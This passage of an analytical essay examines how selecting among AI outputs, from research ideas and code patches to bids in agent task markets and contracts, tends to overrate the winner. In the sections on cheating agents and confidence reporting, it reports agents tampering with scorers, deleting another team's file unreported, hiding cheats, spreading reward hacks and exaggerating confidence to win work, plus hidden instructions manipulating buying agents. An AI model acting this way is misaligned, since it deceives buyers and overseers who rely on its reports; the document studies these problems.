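The model's ranking may also have inflated the reviewers' scores. The model selected roughly the top 4 percent of the distinct ideas on each topic, which would average about 2.2 standard deviations above its mean score, assuming a normal distribution. If the model and the human reviewers overrate the same features, the reviewers will tend to overrate the selected ideas. For example, if the model's scores have a correlation of 0.2 with the reviewers' errors, and those errors have a standard deviation of one point, the reviewers would overrate the selected ideas by an average of 0.44 points.

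The actual correlation is unknown. When Si and colleagues tested whether the ranker could tell the reviewers' top quarter of ideas from their bottom quarter, it was right only 53 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. This suggests that the ranker's judgments agreed little with the reviewers', although many of the ideas in that test had already passed the ranking, which would hide some of the agreement. A human picker probably agrees more with the reviewers, and the hand-picked ideas did score higher overall, at 5.3 compared with 4.8.

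Selection therefore seems to explain a substantial part of the fall in expected effectiveness and very little of the fall in novelty. Much of the rest probably comes from reviewers overrating what the AI proposals contained. Before execution, the overall score closely followed excitement and novelty and had almost no relation to feasibility. Reviewers often assumed the method would work. One was excited by an AI idea that called for native speakers of several languages to rate the results. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Human evaluation was replaced in this way for six AI ideas and none of the experts' ideas. But Si and colleagues found the gap remained when they left those six out, so unrealistic plans for human raters explain little of it.

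To separate the effect of selection from reviewers' overrating of AI ideas, researchers would need to vary the source of the ideas independently of how they are selected. They could carry out random AI ideas from the 200 on each topic alongside the top-ranked ones. They could also ask experts for many ideas each and have the same model pick the best. If scores fell as much for the random AI ideas as for the top-ranked ones, reviewers would be overrating AI ideas in general. If scores fell only for the selected ideas, whether AI or experts wrote them, selection would be the main cause.

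A second panel should also score every proposal before anyone carries it out. Its scores would not include the luck in the first reviews, so any further fall after execution would have to come from mistakes that reviewers share or from changes made during execution. The first study paid $25 per review. At that rate, three new reviews of each of the 43 proposals would cost about $3,200, compared with the more than $110,000 spent on paying people to carry the proposals out.

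*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) also suggests that AI ideas are weaker than they first appear. It compared AI-generated economics papers with human ones and found a larger gap in the quality of the ideas (2.2 standard deviations) than in their execution (0.9).

When testing a proposal only requires running code, the person choosing can test the proposals instead of relying on reviewers. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each proposed 50 ideas for training language models, then wrote and ran the code themselves. Many of the ideas ran successfully, and each model's best idea beat the original baseline. The best of 50 measured results is still likely to be somewhat too high, but running the winning idea again would show by how much.

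### Code that passes its tests

Code is easier to check than a research idea because tests run quickly, but the people who maintain a program also care about things that tests don't measure. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with human judgments of whether code is ready to use. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, and its code passed the tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff examined 15 of the attempts, including four that had passed, and judged none of them ready to use. They estimated that the four would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the tasks.

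The later comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), is larger and used real maintainers. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The changes were for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks. Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 percent of these. METR reports each model's approval rate as a share of that 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent approval scores 50. On this scale, the models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

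Some rejections were about messy code or a project's conventions, but in other cases the change broke something else or didn't fix the problem.

Nobody chose the best of several changes, so this gap is not a winner's curse. The tests ignore the same faults in every candidate, so they overrate the whole pool. Generating more candidates and keeping one that passes is therefore unlikely to help much. In METR's 2025 sample, code that passed the tests had poor documentation and formatting nearly as often as code that failed, though only four attempts passed.

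Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so a different but correct solution may fail. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers found wrongly rejected changes for only one of 27 issues.

METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. It adds that better prompting might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers may therefore be different for current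 models.

### Choosing among freelancers' proposals

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark from OpenAI, includes a task much like choosing among AI proposals. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes the benchmark as a set of more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth over $1 million in total. In some of them, the model reads the technical proposals for a job and has to pick the one the original hiring manager picked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the manager's choice 44.9 percent of the time and completed 26.2 percent of the coding jobs. These scores are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what current models can do.

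Even a perfect score would not prove that a model chooses well. The managers, like the model, chose before anyone did the work, so a model that always agreed with them would repeat their mistakes, including any tendency to favor confident writing. The score also treats all disagreements alike, although choosing a proposal that is almost as good loses the buyer very little value. A better benchmark would have agents carry out all the proposals for a job, run the same tests on each result, and measure how much less value the model's choice produced than the best one. This would have been expensive with freelancers, but it is much cheaper with agents.

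### What language-model judges reward

Buyers with hundreds of proposals will often use a language model to judge them, and these models have biases. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models gave longer answers higher scores. Claude Sonnet 4 favored concise ones, and both it and GPT-4o gave lower scores to answers with filler. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) gave judges that handle both images and text an answer and a wordier version with the same meaning. Some strongly favored the wordier version. The judges also tended to give their own outputs higher scores.

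*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that a judge's own work may be better than the alternatives, so preferring it does not necessarily show bias. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that judges favor any text they find predictable, including text they did not write. If so, using a judge from a different company may not remove the bias, since models trained on similar data probably find similar text predictable.

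If one model writes all the proposals, they may all have a style that the judge likes. The judge's preference is then an error shared by all their scores, and it makes the whole pool look better than a plan from the firm's own staff, or than doing nothing.

If proposals differ in a feature that the judge likes, choosing the highest score selects for that feature. Suppose a judge adds one point for every 100 words of length, regardless of content. Quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, length has a standard deviation of 200 words, and the two are unrelated. On average, the highest-scoring of a hundred proposals will beat the mean score by about 7 points. Half of that lead will come from length, so the winner will be about 350 words longer than a typical proposal. A buyer can check for this by comparing the winners' length with the average, and by asking the judge to score padded copies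 of the same proposal.

Judges may overrate apparent novelty too. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) cites a study called HindSight, which found that the ideas a language model rated as more novel were less likely to match later research. But a truly original idea is also less likely to match what other people went on to do, so this is weak evidence that the judges overrate novelty.

### When agents cheat

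A test result can also mislead when an agent passes without doing the work. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios and counts actions such as tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was using and did not report it.

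The rates range from under 1 percent to over 60 percent. But a buyer who keeps only work that passes needs to know instead what share of passing results involve cheating, which depends on how hard the task is. The last two columns of the table assume that cheating always produces a pass, and that an agent that doesn't cheat passes either 90 or 20 percent of the time.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Share of passes, easy task (90%) | Share of passes, hard task (20%) |
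|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 5% | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 9% | 30% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 20% | 53% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 54% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 65% | 89% |

As with wrong programs that pass imperfect tests, the problem is worst on hard tasks, where few honest attempts succeed. The real shares could be lower, because some cheating fails, or higher, because agents may cheat more when stuck. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found cheating in at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more. The problem seems less common in everyday use, where *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of 8,600 real coding sessions.

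Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government test of hacking skills cheated and that most would not admit it.

Cheating can also spread through a pool of proposals if the agents see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents, in which agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would count. A third of them cheated before they had seen any other submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still did. If most of a pool uses the same trick, the scores will agree, and the buyer may take this as a sign that they are reliable. Agents competing to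 solve the same problem should therefore work separately, and the buyer should keep some tests hidden from all of them.

### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a check can be almost free of these problems. If a proof in a formal language such as Lean passes the proof checker, it is correct unless the checker has a bug, no matter how many attempts the model needed.

The buyer still has to check that the theorem is the intended one. A model that searches long enough for a provable version of a hard problem might find a definition that makes the theorem trivially true. For example, any claim about all even prime numbers greater than 2 is true, because there are none. Someone should therefore read the definitions and the final statement, and confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own. This is usually much less work than reading the whole proof.

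A checker also accepts a trivial identity as readily as a major theorem. Suppose a model proves 1,000 new theorems and a second model scores their importance. If the reliability of those scores is 0.2, the top theorem will score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, but only a fifth of that lead will reflect greater importance. As with the research ideas, it may take years of other people's work to find out which theorems were worth proving.

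## Markets in which AI agents bid for tasks

In a market for tasks, agents have to estimate how well they will do a task before doing it. In a typical round, a coordinating program posts a task, such as a software fault to repair. Each agent replies with a price and a probability that it will succeed. A rule scores each reply, and the agent with the highest score gets the task. A test or another evaluator then checks the result.

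Fradkin and Krishnan built a market like this for software repairs. Their rule scores each bid as

*p* × (value − price) − (1 − *p*) × penalty − expected cost,

where *p* is the agent's stated chance of success and the value is what a finished task is worth to the operator. Suppose the value is 90 credits, the penalty for failure is 30 and the expected cost is 5. An agent that asks for 40 credits and claims a 70 percent chance scores 21. If it claims 90 percent, it scores 37. To reach 37 while still claiming 70 percent, it would have to cut its price to about 17. The actual rule sets a larger penalty for agents that claim a higher chance. But it multiplies the penalty by the stated chance of failure, so an agent that claims to be certain loses nothing from its score.

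### How overconfidence lowers the price

Confidence also affects the price an agent can afford to offer. An agent that spends *c* on an attempt and earns money only if it succeeds breaks even at *c*/*p*. If it also owes a penalty *F* for each failure, its expected profit at a price of *b* is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *c*, so the break-even bid becomes

*b* = [*c* + *F* × (1 − *p*)] / *p*.

The table shows the break-even bid when an attempt costs 10 cents and the penalty is $2.

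| Stated chance of success | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even bid | $1.50 | $1.00 | $0.63 | $0.33 | $0.21 |

An agent that believes its chance is 90 percent when it is really 80 percent can undercut an equally able, accurate rival by 29 cents. If it is paid its own bid for each success, it loses an average of 23 cents per attempt. In general, an agent that believes its chance is *p* when it is really *q* loses (*c* + *F*) × (1 − *q*/*p*) per attempt. A larger penalty therefore increases the loss from the same overconfidence, but it doesn't stop a sincerely overconfident agent from winning, because the agent underestimates how often it will pay the penalty.

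### Six models estimate their own chances

MarketBench (Fradkin and Krishnan, April 2026) asked six models from 2025 to read 93 real software faults, estimate their chance of fixing each one in a single attempt, and forecast how many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, the attempt would use. The researchers compared these forecasts with actual runs and then used them in simulated auctions. A program calculated each model's break-even bid with a $2 penalty and drew a reserve price, the most the buyer would pay, at random between $0 and $1. A model won if its bid was below the reserve price, and it received that price if it fixed the fault.

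| Model | Average stated chance | Pass rate | Auctions won | Expected profit per task | Realized profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.353 | $0.303 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.077 | $0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | $0.062 | $0.064 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.007 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.005 | $0.006 |
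| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | $0.054 | $0.050 |

The models differed much more in confidence than in ability. Across the six, an extra ten points of stated confidence went with less than one extra point of pass rate, though six models are too few to measure this precisely. Only Gemini was overconfident on average. The others were underconfident, and some won almost no work as a result. With a $2 penalty, an agent whose stated chance of passing is below two-thirds must bid more than $1, the highest possible reserve, to break even, even if its tokens are free. GPT-5.2 passed as often as Gemini but won only 5 percent of its auctions.

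Gemini earned more than any other model, but less than its forecasts implied. Its reported profit is hard to reconcile with the other figures. A stated chance of 92.9 percent gives a bid of about 15 cents, and 85 percent of the reserves are higher than that. If Gemini had made that bid on every task, its forecast would have implied a profit of about 33 cents per task, close to the reported figure. But if it passed 80.6 percent of the tasks it won and paid $2 for each failure, it would have earned only 6 or 7 cents per task. Stating its true pass rate would have earned it about 11 cents per task, even though it would have won only about half the auctions.

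Gemini could have earned more than this rough calculation suggests if it had mainly won tasks it could solve. But its forecasts were less accurate than stating a base rate for every task, so it probably couldn't identify those tasks well enough to do this. Gemini clearly won auctions because it was overconfident, but the evidence that it profited from this is weaker.

These simulations don't measure the effect of adding rivals, because each auction had only one bidder. The reserve price was random and unrelated to the task, so beating it gave the model no information about how other agents had assessed the job. The average forecasts suggest that if all six models competed, Gemini might get most of the work without being any better at it. Excluding token costs, its break-even bid would be about $0.15, compared with $0.61 and $0.64 for the two Claude models and more than $1 for the three GPT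 models.

The token forecasts were even less accurate. Gemini forecast about 1,800 tokens per attempt and used about 56,000. Claude Opus 4.5 forecast 14,800 and used 35,800. GPT-5.2-pro was the most accurate, using one and a half times its forecast. These errors would matter most in a contract without a penalty, where the break-even bid is *c*/*p*. Gemini's cost error would make its bid 31 times too low, while stating a 93 percent chance of success instead of 81 percent would lower the bid by only 13 percent.

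Whether a model is overconfident also depends on the tools it will have. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 74 percent when it could run commands, see test results and revise its work. It solved only 48 percent in a simpler environment where each attempt was a single patch, even with two attempts per task. On average it had put its chance of success at 63 percent, which was too low for the first environment and too high for the second. An operator who wants useful forecasts should therefore tell the agents exactly how they will work.

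### A live market with fifty tasks

Fradkin and Krishnan also let the six models bid against one another for those 50 tasks in the simpler environment. If the first winner failed, a different model could make a second attempt. For comparison, they replaced the bidding with a central router, a language model that read each task and chose a model to do it.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
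| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| Central router | 27 |
| Market with agents told their past record | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 24 |

The first two rows show two runs of the same market. Fradkin and Krishnan warn that the six-task gap between the runs is about as large as the differences they were trying to measure, and that any single test on 50 tasks is imprecise. If every result were an independent coin flip, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of five tasks. The trial therefore can't show whether bidding is better or worse than central assignment.

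They attribute the second run's lower score mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively, received more tasks and performed poorly. One would expect this from a winner's curse, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the result.

To test whether knowing their own record would help the models, the researchers gave each one a summary of its pass rate, average stated chance of success and usual underestimate of token use on other tasks. In the 93-task test, the average stated chance across all six models rose from 72.7 to 80.6 percent, close to the pass rate of 79.0 percent. But the forecasts were still slightly worse than stating the base rate for every task, and the average simulated profit barely changed, from $0.085 to $0.082. The summary corrected the models' overall confidence but did little to help them tell which tasks they could solve.

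In the live market, the agents received a stricter instruction to start from their past pass rate, subtract any past overconfidence, and go higher only if the task gave direct evidence of being easier than average. An agent with Gemini's record would start at about 68 percent, 12 points below its actual pass rate. The rule therefore overcorrects for overconfidence, which may be useful when agents are likely to ignore part of the instruction.

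### Calibrating each agent's confidence

The coordinator can also correct the agents' claims itself. *Agora*, the auction in which models bid for parts of a task, uses a calibrator trained on answers to similar tasks to convert an agent's stated confidence into an expected success rate. The agent's bid is this rate raised to a power of at most 1, minus a penalty for expense and slowness. For Grok 4.1, calibration reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 to 2 percentage points.

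With raw confidence, the auction did worse than a single strong model on four of five benchmarks. After calibration, it beat the single model on all five, and the uncalibrated auction by 2 to 10 points. Its advantage over the single model came partly from better bidding and partly from splitting questions into steps. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the splitting accounted for half of the gain. Calibration helped least on scientific programming, probably because the calibrator was trained on competitive programming. On a sixth benchmark, combining facts from several documents, even the uncalibrated auction beat a single model.

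Calibrating each agent separately can still leave a winner's curse when the agents' chances of success depend on a shared factor that each one estimates. Suppose several copies of a model bid for tasks, half of which the model can always solve and half of which it never can. Each copy predicts whether it can solve a task and is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. It reports an 80 percent chance of success if it predicts that it can, and 20 percent if it predicts that it can't. These estimates are perfectly calibrated, but if two copies bid and the more confident one wins, a winner that reported 80 percent succeeds only 73 percent of the time. With four copies, that falls to 63 percent. The winner's estimate doesn't account for its rivals' lower estimates, so a coordinator should calibrate an agent on tasks it won against a similar number of rivals.

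The same problem limits a theoretical result in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's auction, an agent's score is the task's value times the agent's stated chance of success, minus its cost, and the highest score wins. The winner receives the task's full value if the buyer's evaluator accepts the work, and the winner pays the runner-up's score either way. An agent's stated chance of success affects whether it wins but not what it then receives or pays, so any extra tasks it wins by exaggerating are ones on which it expects to lose money.

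The proof assumes that rivals' bids contain no information about an agent's own chance of success. Chen and colleagues show that if those bids could change that chance by at most δ, the agent could gain at most δ times the task's value by misreporting. In the example with two copies, a confident copy's chance falls from 80 to 50 percent when the other copy is doubtful. With δ at 0.3, the limit on a $10 task is $3, which is too high to rule out a substantial incentive to misreport. Even when the assumption holds, the auction only makes agents report what they believe, so a sincerely overconfident agent still wins too often.

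### Scoring plans instead of claims

Agents can also bid without stating probabilities. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) have each agent submit a short plan for the task. They estimate the plan's cost from its length and the agent's price per token, since longer plans tend to lead to longer and less reliable work. They estimate its value from how unpredictable its wording is and from scores of 0 to 5 given by all the agents, including the one that wrote it. The agent whose plan has the best balance of value and cost carries it out.

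The test used four sizes of one model, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, on search and coding tasks that took people up to an hour. The auction solved 67.3 percent of the search tasks, compared with 63.8 percent for the largest model alone, and its average price per token was about 40 percent lower. On coding, it solved 61.1 percent instead of 58.4 percent, at a price about 25 percent lower. On the hardest tasks, the smallest model succeeded only about a fifth as often as the largest, so choosing a small agent by mistake would have sharply reduced the chance of success. Planning and scoring added less than 1 percent to the cost of the work.

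These results suggest that plans can reveal useful differences between agents before anyone does the work. Sometimes the largest model's plan relied on memory or skipped a check, while a smaller model's plan included using its tools. Fradkin and Krishnan object that this is not really a market, because the agents don't set prices based on their own estimates of their costs and chances of success. This may be an advantage for buyers, since agents make such poor estimates.

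But the auction in this design still chooses among estimates, so the winning plan's score will tend to be too high. The scoring also gives agents new ways to look better than they are. An agent can make its plan look cheaper by leaving out steps, much as a contractor can submit a low bid by overlooking part of the job.

Agents that are cheaper than the provisional winner get a second chance. They see pairs of winning and losing plans from similar past tasks and can submit an improved plan. The memory that supplies these pairs records which plans won their auctions, not whether they worked, so an agent could learn to write plans that appeal to the judges without doing better work. This doesn't seem to have happened in these tests. Revised plans more often named specific tools and included extra checks, and the second round raised accuracy by about one point on both kinds of task. Recording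 whether each winning plan succeeded would reduce this risk.

### Learning to bid from profits and losses

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) cites MarketBench as a reason not to rely on what agents say about themselves. In the paper's market, an agent buys a partly finished task, does some work on it and sells it to the next agent. The agent that completes the task collects the final reward. If an agent can spend 2 cents improving a task and then sell it for 10 cents, the unimproved task is worth 8 cents to that agent.

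A small network, separate from the agent's language model, learns this value from what the agent earned after past purchases. In the bidding method that worked best on the researchers' information-gathering test, the agent also learns what fraction of the value to bid, lowering the fraction after a win and raising it after a loss.

This kind of learning can correct for the winner's curse without any theory of auctions. An agent sees the payoff only from tasks it wins, so it learns what a task is worth when it wins, which is what it needs to know to set its bid. If it usually wins by overrating tasks, the disappointing payoffs will lower its estimates. But an agent that undervalues a kind of task rarely wins one, so it has little chance to discover its mistake. If new rivals enter, its past payoffs may also be a poor guide until it has bid in more auctions.

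In the information-gathering test, agents searched separate collections of documents and sold what they found to an agent that wrote the answer. The market succeeded 73.4 percent of the time, compared with 48.4 percent for a single agent using the same small model. A larger model working alone succeeded 78.8 percent of the time but cost about ten times as much. The auction solved 74.8 percent of a set of difficult mathematical problems, compared with 72.6 percent when a prompted model decided when to continue.

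The method needs competition at each step. In a test with a chain of translators, a lone buyer could get the work for almost nothing, so the earlier agents could not recover their costs and the market collapsed. The larger markets also rely on a central model to rate how relevant each agent is to the current task. If that model makes the same mistake about every agent, they may all start from a wrong estimate.

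### Honest overconfidence and exaggeration

An agent may claim a 90 percent chance of success because it believes the figure or because a high figure wins work. MarketBench mainly measures what models believe, since researchers simply asked them to estimate their chances and a program then calculated their bids. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models were overconfident about which tasks they could solve and remained so after repeated failures, although some Claude models improved substantially. By contrast, five models in MarketBench were underconfident, which suggests that the direction of the error depends on the tasks and how researchers ask.

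In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated deliberate exaggeration by keeping each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence fixed, then asking it to report its confidence again. Agents reported confidence 22 percentage points higher when a high report could get their answer selected than when nothing depended on the report. Of the agents that could gain selection by raising their report, 96 percent raised it past the cutoff.

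Charging agents for inaccurate reports reduced the increase to 7 points, but 52 percent of the eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. Under such a rule, the charge for a small exaggeration is small, but an agent that crosses the cutoff gets the full benefit of selection. Suppose selection is worth 5 cents and the charge is $1 times the square of the exaggeration. An agent then profits from adding up to 22 points to its confidence if that gets it selected. Zhou and colleagues largely removed the problem by adjusting the payments to cancel the benefit of selection and giving agents a tool to calculate their payoffs.

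*The Confidence Game* (2026) rules out honest error more directly by telling an agent its true chance of success. The agent still reported high confidence on 56 percent of hard tasks where its chance was low.

Agents can also learn to exaggerate through training, without anyone asking them to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two eight-billion-parameter models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the models to produce more messages like the winners. After training, 2.60 percent of one model's sales pitches were misleading, up from 2.28 percent. Real people preferred its pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

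El and Zou report in their abstract that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the 14 percent is a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60. Some other changes were larger, such as the second model's disinformation on social media, which rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts, while the first model's fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. Harmful behavior increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behavior, so training on what wins can make models less truthful, but the size of the effect varies greatly.

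Because of the winner's curse, training agents on winning bids could teach them to overstate their chances of success. Suppose agents' stated chances scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a developer trains the next version on the more confident claim from each pair. If the new version copies those claims, it will overstate its chances by 5.6 percentage points on average, even though no agent meant to mislead anyone. Repeating the process could add to the error. To avoid this, the developer should train agents on the results of completed tasks and include estimates from agents that lost.

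An operator can measure overconfidence and exaggeration separately by asking an agent for its chance of success twice, once when nothing depends on the answer and once as part of a bid. If the agent answers 85 percent outside a bid and 95 percent in one, and succeeds on 75 percent of such tasks, it is overconfident by ten points and exaggerates by another ten. A calibrator can use past results to correct the combined error, but an agent that expects its claims to be discounted has a reason to exaggerate more. A lasting correction therefore also requires payments that make exaggeration unprofitable, or a reputation that the agent can lose.

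### Buyers that take the first offer

All of this assumes that the buyer compares the bids and picks the best-looking one. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found that AI buying agents often don't. In their simulated market, some agents looked for restaurants or contractors for customers, and others represented the businesses. The buying agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and almost never chose the third. Responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

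A buyer that takes the first offer avoids some of the overestimation that comes from choosing among many bids, but it loses the benefit of comparing them. If it takes the first offer that looks good enough, it still tends to accept overestimates. Sellers then have more reason to answer quickly than to improve their work or estimate it carefully.

When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, the value customers received fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 using minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the longer list led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers. This loss is separate from the winner's curse, and lowering the winner's estimate would not recover it.

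Some sellers could also win by manipulating the buyer's agent. The researchers gave businesses fake awards, fake customer reviews or hidden instructions telling the agent to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent many more payments to the businesses that used them.

The experiments used 2025 models and simple purchases, so current agents may compare offers more carefully. A buyer can reduce the advantage of speed by scoring all the bids together after a fixed deadline, as Fradkin and Krishnan did with a 90-second bidding window. If a language model does the scoring, the buyer can present the same bids in several random orders and check whether the winner changes.

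## Contracts: who pays when the winning agent overstated

However carefully a buyer compares bids, the winner may still have overstated its chances. The contract then determines who pays for the difference.

An organization that hires an AI agent as a contractor settles four things before the work starts: what the agent will deliver, what the buyer will pay, how someone will check the work, and what happens if it falls short. *Agents Companion* proposes a contract format that mainly covers deliverables and checks. Under this format, the agent can test its drafts against the agreed specifications and revise them until they pass, which is another reason to keep some checks hidden. The agent can also split a large task into subcontracts in the same format.

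Tomašev and colleagues propose that a buyer delegate a task only if someone can verify the result. If checking the whole task is too costly or subjective, the buyer should divide it until each part is checkable. Dividing works better for software than for plans, because a firm can check the cost table, the schedule and the legal review of a reorganization without learning whether it is a good idea.

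They also hold each agent responsible for the subcontractors it hires. If agent B hires agent C and C's part fails, the buyer claims against B, which then has to recover the money from C. B is also a buyer that picked the best-looking bid, so it bears the loss if C overstated that bid, unless its contract with C says otherwise.

Companies often hire an outside firm to install their agents. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advises these companies to begin the scope of work by describing the business process, including which decisions the agent may make and where a person must review them. This makes it easier to determine later who was at fault for a failure.

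### Paying for attempts or for success

Suppose a finished task is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60, and an attempt costs the agent's operator 45. The agent states a 90 percent chance of success, but its real chance is 60 percent.

If the buyer pays whether or not the attempt succeeds, it expects to gain 0.9 × 100 − 60 = 30 but gains 0.6 × 100 − 60 = 0 on average, while the operator makes 15 either way. If the buyer pays only for success, it expects to gain 0.9 × 40 = 36 but gains 0.6 × 40 = 24 on average. The operator then expects to make 0.9 × 60 − 45 = 9 but loses 9 on average.

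The table also includes two other contracts. In one, the buyer pays half the price regardless of the outcome and the other half on success. In the other, the buyer pays only on success, and the operator puts down a deposit of 40, which the buyer keeps if the operator fails.

| Payment rule | Buyer expects | Buyer gets | Operator expects | Operator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | 30 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
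| Half guaranteed, half on success | 33 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| On success | 36 | 24 | 9 | −9 |
| On success, with a deposit of 40 | 40 | 40 | 5 | −25 |

Under every rule, the two sides together get 30 less on average than they expected, because a success is worth 100 and the agent succeeds 30 percentage points less often than it said. The contract only determines how they split that shortfall.

Payment per attempt rewards exaggeration, since the operator profits from any claim that wins the job. Under payment on success, an operator that knows its real chance is 60 percent would refuse the job at a price of 60, because it needs at least 45/0.6 = 75 to break even. At a price of 80, however, it would make an average of 3 per attempt, so falsely claiming a 90 percent chance would still be profitable if it won the job. The buyer would then gain 12 on average, compared with 16 from an honest rival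 with an 80 percent chance at the same price.

### Metered charges

Many AI companies charge for the tokens or actions an agent uses, whether or not it succeeds. The buyer may receive an estimate of the bill, but the estimate does not bind the seller.

In the MarketBench tests, Claude Opus 4.5 used about 2.4 times as many tokens as it had forecast. If a bill estimated at 60 grew by the same factor, it would come to 145. With a 60 percent chance of success, the buyer would lose 85 on average instead of gaining the expected 30. If the operator's costs are still three-quarters of the bill, its profit would rise from 15 to 36. The operator gains from the underestimate, so its only reason to correct the estimate is to keep the customer.

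Charges per action may be even harder to predict. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Per-Action Pricing Is Especially Bad for AI Agents* points out that the software running an agent often handles retries, tool calls and error recovery on its own. Developers therefore can't count the actions in advance by reading their own code.

A spending cap limits the buyer's loss, but the agent may reach the cap before finishing the job. To make the seller bear the cost of an estimate that was too low, the contract has to combine the cap with payment only for finished work.

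### Deposits and disputes

The deposit of 40 fully protects the buyer in the example, because the buyer gains 40 whether the agent succeeds or fails. It also discourages operators from knowingly exaggerating. But it gives a dishonest buyer more reason to reject good work, since the buyer could keep the work, the price and the deposit.

To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues would place the money in escrow, where neither side controls it. The work counts as successful unless the buyer challenges it within a set period and puts up a bond that matches the operator's deposit. If a program can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents does.

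The bond discourages false complaints, but also some justified ones. Suppose a buyer that wins the dispute recovers its payment of 60 and collects the deposit of 40, while a buyer that loses forfeits a bond of 40. A challenge is then worthwhile only if the buyer has at least a 29 percent chance of winning, so the buyer may accept work that it believes is bad but would struggle to prove bad. If a fault is found after the period ends, the operator loses reputation but no money, which is a serious gap for work that passes its tests and disappoints later.

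They also suggest that an agent that abandons a job should pay the increase in price, if any, when the buyer auctions the job again. If the agent bid 60 and its replacement charges 80, the first agent owes 20. This penalty suits the winner's curse because it is largest when the original bid was far below what others would charge. However, it does not apply to an agent that finishes the job badly, and it may be too small if the second auction selects another agent that has underestimated the work.

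### When the agent is sincerely wrong, or the operator can't pay

As in the markets for tasks, a penalty doesn't stop a sincerely overconfident agent from winning, and it can even widen that agent's price advantage. With payment only on success and no deposit, the overconfident agent expects to break even at a bid of 50, while an equally able rival that knows its chance of success is 60 percent needs 75. A deposit of 40 raises these bids to about 54 and 102, which nearly doubles the gap.

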